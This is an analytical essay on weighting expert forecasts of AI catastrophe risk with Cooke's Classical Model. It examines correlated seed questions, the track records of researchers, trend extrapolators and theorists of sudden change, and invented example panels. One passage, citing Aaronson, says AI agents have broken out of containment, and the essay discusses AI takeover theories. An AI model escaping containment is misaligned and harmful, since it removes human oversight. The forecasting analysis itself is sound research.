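Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there, though he adds that some experts disagree. A good reason to doubt that there is a problem is that errors in AI forecasts are not independent. If a single change, such as a new training method, makes AI improve faster than expected, scores in mathematics, programming and reading all rise at the same time. Someone who failed to foresee the change will get every question wrong because of one mistake.

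In the XPT, if the four AI results were independent, the experts' higher probabilities would amount to a likelihood ratio of

(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65.

That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If all four results came from one surprise, the ratio would be closer to the ratio for a single question, which is between about two and four.

The Classical Model also assumes independence when it computes calibration scores. Suppose a panel answers ten AI seed questions after a year of surprisingly fast progress. All ten true answers fall between an engineer's 50% and 95% values. Five fall between a superforecaster's 50% and 95% values, and the other five fall above her 95% value. The formula gives the engineer a calibration score of 0.001 and the superforecaster 0.00002, so if their ranges are equally narrow, the engineer gets about 48 times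 the weight.

Now suppose the errors on any two seeds have a correlation of r = 0.5. A standard approximation for the number of independent questions that would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8.

With 1.8 instead of ten, the engineer scores about 0.41 and the superforecaster about 0.22. The engineer then gets less than twice the superforecaster's weight, and neither score is low enough to exclude either forecaster. The r of 0.5 is invented, but it does not seem high for a set of AI benchmarks in a single year.

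This defence of the generalists gets weaker each time they miss in the same direction. Forecasts were too low in Steinhardt's contests, in the XPT and again in LEAP, and Alexander says this has happened every year. By 2025 the generalists had seen several such surprises and could have allowed for another. But the experts on LEAP had seen them too, and their forecasts were much like the superforecasters'. The repeated misses are therefore evidence against both groups' judgment of AI's pace, but little evidence about which group is better.

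### Who would gain weight

If all the seed questions were about AI and drew on the record since 2022, calibration weighting would probably favour domain experts. They did better than superforecasters on all four of the XPT's AI questions, and Todd puts them ahead on LEAP. The advantage is modest once the correlation between questions is taken into account, and it might not last if superforecasters keep revising their forecasts faster.

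The weights go to individuals, so some generalists would gain influence too. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The differences between groups are small by comparison. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. Those superforecasters would receive more weight after a year of fast AI progress.

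With mixed seeds, the near-tie in the XPT suggests that neither group would gain much. But the XPT's climate questions compared superforecasters with climate specialists, whereas on an AI panel machine-learning engineers would be answering questions about hydrogen. The engineers would probably do worse than the climate specialists did, so mixed seeds would tend to favour the generalists.

Questions about politics would probably also favor generalists. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with strong records on AI built those records mostly by predicting AI capabilities, and that they have done worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. Superforecasters earned their label largely on geopolitical questions. A panel scored on five seed questions about benchmarks and ten about elections, regulation and energy would therefore probably give generalists more influence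 than engineers, even though the engineers have the better record on AI.

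## Records of AI researchers, trend extrapolators and theorists of sudden change

The domain experts in the XPT and LEAP were a mix of academics, company staff, trend extrapolators and people who expect a sudden jump, so their scores don't show which of these groups knew the most. Academic researchers have answered large surveys since 2016, and trend extrapolators have published many dated forecasts, but theorists of sudden change have made few forecasts that anyone can score.

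### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. In its 2016 survey, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander later checked their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no bias in either direction. The median date was too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The researchers predicted that AI would manage the history essay in 2023, the same year Alexander gives. Their only bad miss was on the video game Angry Birds, where they were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then.

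AI Impacts asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022. When Alexander wrote, nine milestones had arrived before their median dates. None could yet have been late, because the earliest median date was 2024, so this count is a little unfair to the researchers. A fairer test uses the date by which they gave each milestone a 10% chance. If they were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived before that date, but eight already had. If the milestones were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would miss by this much only about 1% of the time.

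These milestones were not independent. ChatGPT reached five of them at once, three months after the survey, when the researchers' median forecasts for those five were between four and ten years away. AI had already reached three others before the survey began. For example, a poker program had beaten champions in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. Many of the researchers apparently did not follow AI outside their own specialty.

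Alexander suspects that respondents mostly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. In the only six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date slipped by three years. Someone who always says "about six years from now" would have looked accurate about the history essay in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. A panel weighted by the 2016 answers would have given this person more weight just before the habit stopped working.

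Wording also affects the answers. In 2016, the median forecast was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply, though AI Impacts had meant the two questions to be equivalent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a larger survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted in October 2023, fourteen months after the previous round. AI Impacts found that the expected arrival of human-level AI had become one to five decades earlier. The new survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, which may explain some of the shift. Still, researchers whose dates move that far so quickly probably don't have a settled view of when human-level AI will arrive.

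### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In September 2026, AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of another, the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Brune and van Erven (2026) write in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* that people will probably remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed, partly because of these two results.

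Hardly anyone had expected this so soon.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | When AI would solve such a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| LEAP experts (median) | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% in 2026 |

Todd reports the researchers' median, which comes from another AI Impacts survey. Murphy and colleagues describe the LEAP question as also counting AI that only gave substantial help. Alexander reports the 5%. Todd himself forecast a 7% chance by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

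The researchers look much worse than the 2026 forecasters, but the difference is smaller than the dates suggest. Suppose that a researcher with a median of 2054 thinks a solution is equally likely in each year until one arrives. Her chance of a solution within two years is

1 − 0.5^(2/29.5) ≈ 4.6%,

so she gave 2026's events about the same probability as forecasters who had seen another 18 months of progress. The forecasters did expect faster progress, since their 5% covered only the remaining half of the year. That works out at about 10% a year, compared with the researcher's 2.3%. But a seed question that asked only whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2026 would have scored the two groups almost equally.

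A few people made much bolder forecasts. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. Todd counts Schmidt among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and notes that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". But *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded public forecasts, marks Marcus correct for predicting that no single system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

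### Company leaders and staff

According to Todd, academic researchers were too cautious about the past 18 months, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He says that anyone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. He found this rule after the fact, and it covers a wide range of dates, but it would still have been more accurate than the median academic.

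The individual forecasts are more mixed. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as false by September. It also grades as "mostly false" Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, did better with his 2025 prediction that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, though only half the time. At 80% reliability, the record was about three hours in May, so whether he was right depends on a success rate that he didn't state.

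AI companies' forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced came at least a year ahead of that schedule.

Anthropic made the boldest official forecast, and its deadline has not quite passed. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the White House in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood's analyst was sceptical and noted that no other AI company seemed to have an official date. The results in mathematics fit the forecast, but it covered most disciplines and also required AI to do long projects independently.

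These records come from statements that attracted attention. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of its graded forecasts were too optimistic, the opposite of what the surveys show. It warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. Company leaders also use such statements to raise money. None of this shows how a typical engineer at an AI company would score. The best evidence is second-hand. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions that some company researchers its authors respect expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the authors did, and were "doubling down".

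### Simple trend rules and the people who use them

In the XPT, individual participants failed to beat either a simple rule that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. The median of all participants' forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This result covers all 38 resolved questions, not only those on AI, and the institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. It isn't clear that the trend rule would have won on the AI questions alone. Someone also has to choose which trend to extend and from what date, and that choice made a big difference for FrontierMath. So the rule's success supports giving weight to people who start from measured trends, but those people can still differ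 greatly.

The AI Digest's survey is the closest thing to a test of such people. Around the end of 2024, respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025. RE-Bench, the only benchmark below not scored as a percentage, consists of machine-learning problems on which a strong human solution scores 1.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
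| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and their errors went in both directions. The forecasts about the wider world were worse, and Epoch AI suggests this was because forecasters had less good data to extrapolate.

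Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting value of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and by the end of that year the three companies' revenue was closer to $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The outdated figure and the low growth forecast contributed about equally to the miss. An expert who used a ready-made trend without checking it would have scored worse because of someone else's mistake.

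The respondents expected far more people to be worried about AI by the end of the year. Epoch AI thinks many of them simply chose a small round number, but some who answered above 5% had expected job losses and safety fears to cause a sharp rise. Governments' response to AI depends partly on public concern, so misjudging it matters for a person's estimates of catastrophe even if they are excellent at forecasting benchmarks.

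Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as the rest, although they made higher benchmark forecasts. Benchmark scores might not settle how soon it will arrive. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil are both well-known extrapolators, but Lifland expects human-level AI much sooner than Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, their crucial disagreement is over how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, so both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about when it will arrive.

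### Ajeya Cotra's two years

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, finished third in the AI Digest's survey. Reviewing her answers in January 2026, she found that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and had predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. She then published forecasts for 2026, and most of her errors in those were underestimates.

She had expected the METR time horizon at 50% success to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a little because recent growth looked faster. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog where she publishes her forecasts, calls her original figure much too conservative and gives a new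 guess of more than 100 hours. The true figure may never be known, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure it. Its 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If organisers used this as a seed question, fast progress might force them to drop it, and the people who had expected that progress would get no credit.

Cotra had also listed five tasks she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August. From the easier list, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a simple visual novel. From the harder list, it was nowhere near organising a wedding, but it had arguably done one task, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. AI had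 proved results of that standard, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough.

She concludes that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Even so, her probabilities held up quite well. With more than four months left in the year, AI had done about three of the five tasks she had given an 80% chance and one of the five she had given a 20% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect four and one by the end of the year. Her largest underestimates were in mathematics and software, where progress was fastest. She says several people whose views she respects told her in January that these forecasts were probably too bullish.

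Cotra's record shows the risk of scoring a panel on one year. Extrapolators slightly more cautious than her would have scored better on most benchmarks in 2025, and bolder ones would have scored better in early 2026, although her method had not changed much.

### The Olympiad bet

The bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano is a rare case of a leading theorist of sudden change giving a probability for a near-term event. Yudkowsky thought there was a more than 16% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expects AI to advance more smoothly, put the chance below 8%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

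Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal unlikely. If we take their probabilities as exactly 16% and 8%, the likelihood ratio is two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who had given Yudkowsky's general picture of AI progress a 25% chance, with Christiano's as the only alternative, should raise it to 40%. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to one, in Christiano's favour.

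Even doubling the odds is probably too much. The bet was about how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and fast progress can be smooth. In 2025 the models reached gold but all failed on the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest, and in 2026 several systems got full marks. This looks at least as much like steady improvement as a sudden jump. The result is more damaging to the XPT's superforecasters, whose 2.3% forecast was about a seventh of Yudkowsky's figure.

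### How AI 2027 has fared

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains far more predictions that can be checked. Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their co-authors describe the development of AI month by month. In their scenario, AI fully automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, across the AI 2027 scenario's measurable predictions, events moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A later update raised the pace estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. By September 2026,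 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest company.

These errors are small compared with those of most experts. Progress on FrontierMath, for example, was at least three times as fast as LEAP's median expert had predicted.

But the scenario's authors are grading themselves, and the result depends on how they combine the predictions, which they average within categories first. If they had counted every prediction equally, the early figure of 65% would have been a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, partly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. *AI 2027* also describes only the story its authors thought most likely, without a probability for each event, so the Classical Model couldn't score it.

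A more important problem concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, because that speedup causes the sudden jump in the scenario. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this was by far the weakest category, at 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in April 2025, which makes later progress look slow, and that the rate of improvement was similar to what they had expected. This is a fair defence of the trend they predicted, but it also means they misjudged the starting point of the quantity that matters most to their theory.

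The jump is still untested, because the scenario places it in 2027. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, acknowledges on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that most of the early predictions simply extended benchmark trends, while the later ones depend on a more controversial theory of AI improving itself. Lifland expects plenty of evidence on that theory to appear before AI reaches human level, but worries that people will not change their minds in response because the evidence will be hard to interpret.

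Even forecasters who expect sudden change revise their dates much as trend extrapolators do. During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their expected dates later. Then, in the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributes the earlier dates mainly to new measurements of how fast coding agents were improving.

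### Who would gain weight

If the seed questions were about AI benchmarks a year ahead, trend extrapolators who follow the field closely would probably gain the most weight. The AI Digest's respondents came close on four of five benchmarks in 2025, whereas academic researchers in the 2022 survey gave eight milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. The comparison is imperfect, since the researchers were answering harder questions over longer periods, and most of them had not volunteered for a forecasting exercise. Individual academics who keep up with the newest systems might do as well as anyone. Company staff might too, but they have hardly any separate forecasting record.

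Theorists of sudden change have the records that are hardest to assess. Apart from the bet, Yudkowsky's record consists mostly of the old predictions that Garfinkel criticised and of remarks that can't be scored. His entry in *2025 in AI predictions* is a partly joking comment that five years until the end of humanity would be a lot of time. Aaronson (2026) gives the theorists some indirect credit in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He recalls that even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science once said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment or solved Millennium problems, and both have now happened. But those colleagues were arguing that many warning signs would come before any AI could take over the world. The arrival of these signs is a reason to take the danger more seriously, but it also counts against the version of the theory in which the jump comes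 without warning.

A panel would not have to rely on these old records, because theorists would answer the same seed questions as everyone else. Some would probably do well. *AI 2027* combines a theory of sudden change with careful extrapolation, and its forecasts for the period before that change have been better than most. A theorist who argues mainly from first principles and pays little attention to benchmarks would probably fall below the cut-off. Performance weighting would therefore choose among the theorists by how well they extend trends, a skill they share with their opponents, and the chosen few would represent the whole school on the question of catastrophe.

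## How the choice of seed questions can decide the result

Seed questions about benchmarks would probably favour people who follow AI closely, and questions about politics would probably favour generalists. The people who write the questions can therefore change the pooled risk estimate a lot, even unintentionally. A small invented panel shows how much.

### One panel, two sets of questions

The panel has three members. A generalist puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.38%, a trend extrapolator puts it at 3%, and a theorist of sudden change puts it at 20%. These figures are illustrative, since real members of each group vary widely. There is no cut-off, and the three panel members' ranges are equally narrow, so the weights depend only on calibration.

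Suppose the organisers write ten seed questions about slow-moving institutions, such as a regulator's budget next year or the number of countries that will have ratified a treaty. The generalist expects little change, and her ranges contain all ten true answers. The theorist expects upheaval, and half of the true answers fall below her lowest value. If the ten questions are about benchmark scores instead, and AI advances quickly that year, the theorist's ranges contain every true answer, while half of the answers fall above the generalist's highest value.

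In the table, the four numbers in brackets show how many true answers fell in each of an expert's four bins, from lowest to highest. The calibration score and the weight follow.

| Seed questions | Generalist | Trend extrapolator | Theorist of sudden change | Pooled risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten on institutions | (0, 5, 5, 0); 0.55; 69% | (2, 5, 3, 0); 0.24; 31% | (5, 4, 1, 0); 0.00026; 0.03% | 1.2% |
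| Ten on benchmarks | (0, 1, 4, 5); 0.00026; 0.03% | (0, 3, 5, 2); 0.24; 31% | (0, 5, 5, 0); 0.55; 69% | 14.8% |
| All twenty | (0, 6, 9, 5); 0.011; 1.6% | (2, 8, 8, 2); 0.62; 97% | (5, 9, 6, 0); 0.011; 1.6% | 3.2% |
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.8% |

The benchmark questions give a pooled risk about twelve times as high as the institutional ones, although nobody has changed their mind about catastrophe.

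Using all twenty questions avoids choosing between the two sets, but it makes the extrapolator look better calibrated than he is on either one. He scores 0.24 on each set and 0.62 on the two together. He expected slightly too much change from institutions and slightly too little from AI, so his misses fall at opposite ends and together look like those of a well-calibrated expert. The Classical Model doesn't correct for this because it counts the answers in each bin regardless of subject. He deserves some of the increase, since he was never badly wrong on either subject. But the pooled risk of 3.2% is almost entirely his opinion. If he left the panel, the other two would tie and the pooled risk would be 10.2%.

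Cooke's standard reply to doubts about the relevance of seed questions is to contrast an accurate expert with an overconfident one. But the generalist is accurate on one set of questions and overconfident on the other, so the reply works only after people have agreed which set is relevant.

### Why a set of questions favours one school

The subject of the seed questions matters most in the invented example, and there is some evidence that it matters in practice. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their own field, which is a reason to prefer seed questions about AI. But whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on how governments and companies respond, and someone who understands benchmarks may know little about that.

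Seeds can be unsuitable even when they come from the right field. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel on space debris whose seeds asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed they were growing, but the figures looked random. Cooke and Goossens concluded that the seeds were a poor choice because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply. A panel on AI could have the same problem if its seeds asked about a benchmark whose yearly gains depend mostly on which company happens to run the test.

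How far ahead the seed questions look also affects who scores well. Suppose one forecaster expects METR's time horizon for AI tasks to double every four months, and another expects it to double every eight. After three months, their central forecasts differ by only 30%, which is probably well inside the range that either would state. After two years, one expects a 64-fold increase and the other an eightfold one. The two forecasters would therefore score about equally on short-range seeds. Long-range seeds would separate them, but the panel would have to wait two years for its weights.

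Questions on which almost nothing changes favour people who habitually expect little change. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the 172 XPT questions, and many of those were of this kind, which helped the rule that predicted no change. Dropping such questions would favour people who habitually expect upheaval. There is no natural share of them to aim for, because anyone can write an unlimited number.

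The AI Digest's survey for 2025 leaned the other way. According to Epoch AI, it was meant to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI automates AI research and its capabilities then surge. About half the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. Of the ten questions that resolved, only the one on public concern ended close to its starting value. OpenAI's risk ratings rose in all three categories that could be scored, every benchmark score rose a lot, and revenue grew several-fold.

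Respondents who expected human-level AI soon had no advantage on this question set, so seed questions built around a worldview don't necessarily favor the people who hold it. But nearly all respondents followed AI closely, so the result doesn't show how a specialist in elections or regulation would have scored.

Surprises are the hardest thing to include in a set of seed questions. Suppose a theorist thinks a sudden jump is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. Even if she is right, nine out of ten one-year tests will contain no jump, and her rivals will do well on those. Organisers can also only write questions about developments they have imagined. Surprises sometimes force them to drop a question, too. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025, so no forecasts on that question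 counted.

A Dutch study of dike failure had a related problem. The seeds were ratios of predicted to measured water levels, at levels about two metres above the baseline, and the targets were the same ratios at levels more than three and a half metres above it. The seeds closely matched the targets in subject and form, but an expert could still be accurate about ordinary high water and wrong about a flood. Seed questions about benchmark scores differ much more from target questions about an AI catastrophe.

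Organisers may not notice that they are making this choice. When the forecasting platform Metaculus faced a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI were "near chance", it replied that the claim depends on either counting only a small subset of its questions or accepting a questionable premise. It said that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines across all its AI questions. Metaculus has an interest in the answer, but both sides were judging forecasts from the same platform.

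### Many questions about one belief

If most of the seed questions depend on how fast AI improves, they test one belief many times. Questions about different AI benchmarks may do this, because scores on the benchmarks are strongly correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of AI models that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, and the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. A model's release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. However, three factors predicted scores on a left-out benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly finds that one capability number predicts most scores well, but it cites an analysis in which Burnham needed a second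 component. Models that score high on that component are strong at coding and poor at vision and mathematics.

These are correlations between models' scores. The correlation that matters for a panel is between forecasters' errors, and it could be lower. If every forecaster knows that benchmarks rise together and allows for it, only the unexpected part of the rise affects their calibration. The AI Digest's median forecasts were too high on some questions and too low on others, although Epoch AI suspects that the benchmarks reflect a common capability. So a year of AI progress doesn't always cause errors in the same direction on every question.

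This problem also arises outside AI. In the study of Dutch office rents, the 16 seeds were four quarterly indices for each of four cities, so a single change in the property market could affect them all. Only four of the 16 true answers were above the equally weighted pool's median. In a study of how fast radioactive particles settle out of the air, 13 of the 14 true answers were above it. The equally weighted pool got a calibration score of 0.001, and one expert received all the weight. If the same cause pushed up those 13 answers, the test measured little more than who had anticipated it.

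Calibration scores assume that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines how far dependence distorts the scores. A perfectly calibrated expert can score very badly because of one anomaly shared across seeds. In Calleo's simulations, about 3% of calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with ten independent seeds, compared with 14% with strongly dependent seeds.

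Adding seeds of the same kind made this worse. The share of calibrated experts who scored below 0.05 was 39% with 30 strongly dependent seeds and 68% with 100. The formula counts each new question as independent evidence, even though most of that evidence repeats what earlier questions showed.

Calleo's simplest correction divides the quantity in the scoring formula by a "design effect" δ, which measures how much the seeds repeat each other. The effective number of seeds is then N/δ. If every pair of seeds has the same correlation r, his formula for the usual four bins becomes

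δ = 1 + (N − 1)(0.27r + 0.21r² + 0.15r³ + …).

For ten seeds and r = 0.5, δ is about 2.9, so the ten seeds are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The standard approximation for correlated measurements gives 1.8. This is too low here because sorting answers into four bins hides some of the correlation.

Applying this correction to the invented panel raises the generalist's score on the benchmark questions from 0.00026 to 0.09, and her weight from 0.03% to 5%. The pooled risk falls from 14.8% to 11.8%. If the institutional questions are equally dependent, the pooled risk based on them rises from 1.2% to 2.5%. The choice of questions still changes the result almost fivefold, because the correction makes the test less decisive but doesn't show which test is relevant.

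Dependence between seed questions can also matter in real studies. Calleo recalculated 45 of them using assumed design effects. An effect of 1.25, which is quite small, moved more than 5% of the total weight in 29% of the studies. An effect of 2 did so in 44%, but changed which expert had the most weight in only 9%. He also estimated the dependence directly in three studies with structured questions. One panel on political violence had 21 seeds, eight of which asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. By his main estimate, the 21 seeds were worth about 11 independent ones.

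Calleo acknowledges a deeper difficulty, which is that all the experts face the same set of true answers. If most of the answers are above an expert's middle values, either she is biased or the world deviated from what a reasonable person would have expected, and the seeds alone can't show which. Critics of the generalist on the AI panel would say that she underestimates AI, while she would say that it was an unusual year. Calleo suggests looking at earlier data on the same quantities. Generalists have missed in the same direction on AI before, which weakens her explanation, but a few years are a small sample.

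The correction also requires analysts to decide which questions resemble each other and how far a shared influence extends. In the political violence study, reasonable choices gave between 8 and 15 effective seeds, and the leading expert's corrected score ranged from 0.011 to 0.10. The same expert could therefore fall clearly below or clearly above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Still, reporting the effective number of seeds takes little effort and would show readers when twenty questions provide only as much information as seven independent ones. Calleo recommends recording each seed's attributes, such as its region and period, when the organisers write it. An AI panel could record the subject, the year and whether the answer depends on the release of stronger models.

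### What the technical remedies fix

Writing more seed questions helps only if the new ones differ from the old. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them gives at most as much information as about 15 independent questions. De Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, tested how much the calibration scores of several kinds of pool changed when she removed experts or questions from 49 past studies. The scores were more stable in studies with more experts. With more questions, they were more stable for some kinds of pool but showed no clear trend for others.

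Organisers could instead let each camp nominate some of the questions. This would make it harder for anyone to complain that the test was unfair. It could also produce strong evidence, because a theorist who does badly on questions she chose can't easily blame the questions. But if each camp nominates questions it is good at, the result will resemble that of the invented panel, where the generalist and the theorist each do best on questions from their own field and the extrapolator gets nearly all the weight.

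The organisers also have to decide how many camps there are. Suppose they count trend extrapolators as a separate camp, which nominates ten more benchmark questions, and the answers fall into everyone's bins as they did for the first ten. The pooled risk then rises from 3.2% to 4.7%. If political scientists nominate ten more institutional questions instead, it falls from 3.2% to 2.7%. Theorists who expect smooth trends right up to a sudden break may have no distinctive near-term questions to nominate.

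A better rule might be to choose questions that bear on the target. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark built on this idea, measures how well AI systems break an "ultimate question", such as whether the United States will have a recession in the next two years, into smaller questions whose answers would change people's beliefs about it. One of its examples is whether investment in AI data centres will level off or shrink in the next six months.

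For AI risk, this would filter out seeds that everyone considers irrelevant. But the best such question in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues was expected to bring worried and sceptical forecasters only about one percentage point closer together. The two sides also disagreed about which events matter, so someone would have to decide whose beliefs a good question should move. And many candidates were yes-or-no questions about unlikely events, and the usual form of the Classical Model can't score such questions.

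Fixing the subjects in advance is a more modest remedy. The organisers might commit to five subjects with four questions each before anyone writes a question or knows an answer. They then couldn't add benchmark questions after a year of fast AI progress to get the result they want. But they could still choose subjects they expect to favour one side, and forecasters' past records make it fairly easy to guess which subjects those are.

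They also need to decide how to combine the scores from different subjects. On the invented panel, scoring all twenty questions together gives a pooled risk of 3.2%. Averaging each expert's two calibration scores gives 8.0%, because the generalist and the theorist each still get credit for the subject they did well on. Multiplying the two scores gives 3.0%, because a very low score on either subject leaves an expert with little weight. Averaging suits a panel of specialists, while multiplying suits a panel whose members must all understand both subjects.

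Scores on small groups of questions are also very noisy. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 65% chance of missing at most one answer out of four, so she would usually look fine on any one subject.

Limits on individual weights address a different weakness, which is that one expert can get all the weight. Calleo's simulations give some support for spreading the weight. They used panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and tested the pools on new questions. With the Classical Model's usual cut-off, one or two experts got nearly all the weight, and the pool's errors ranged from 6% smaller to 1% larger than those of equal weighting. Without the cut-off, several experts shared the weight, and the errors were 16% to 19% smaller.

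These were simulated experts, and dropping a cut-off is not the same as setting a maximum. On the invented panel, a maximum of 50% narrows the gap between the two sets of questions only a little, from 1.2% and 14.8% to 1.7% and 11.5%. On the combined set, the extrapolator loses almost half of his weight to the other two, and the pooled risk roughly doubles from 3.2% to 6.6%, mostly because a theorist who scored only 0.011 gets 25% of the weight. The lowest possible maximum for three experts is a third each, which is equal weighting. On a larger panel, a limit on individuals would not restrain ten extrapolators who think alike and hold 10% each, so the organisers would need to limit whole schools and decide who belongs to which.

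The most useful check is to recompute the result with whole groups of seed questions removed. Practitioners usually remove one question at a time, which catches some problems. Cooke told Nane and Hanea that removing a single seed can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of two or three. In the Dutch study of rents, removing any one of eight seeds changed the weighted pool about as much as the experts differed, because two portfolio managers swapped ranks.

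But this check can miss the combined effect of related questions. On the invented panel with all twenty seeds, removing any single question leaves the pooled risk between 3.0% and 4.2%, but removing all the benchmark questions gives 1.2%, and removing all the institutional ones gives 14.8%. Calleo makes the same point about cross-validation. If analysts split dependent seeds at random, the same surprise affects both the questions that set the weights and those that test them. Experts who were right about that surprise then score well, even if they are not well calibrated in general. He recommends keeping related seeds together.

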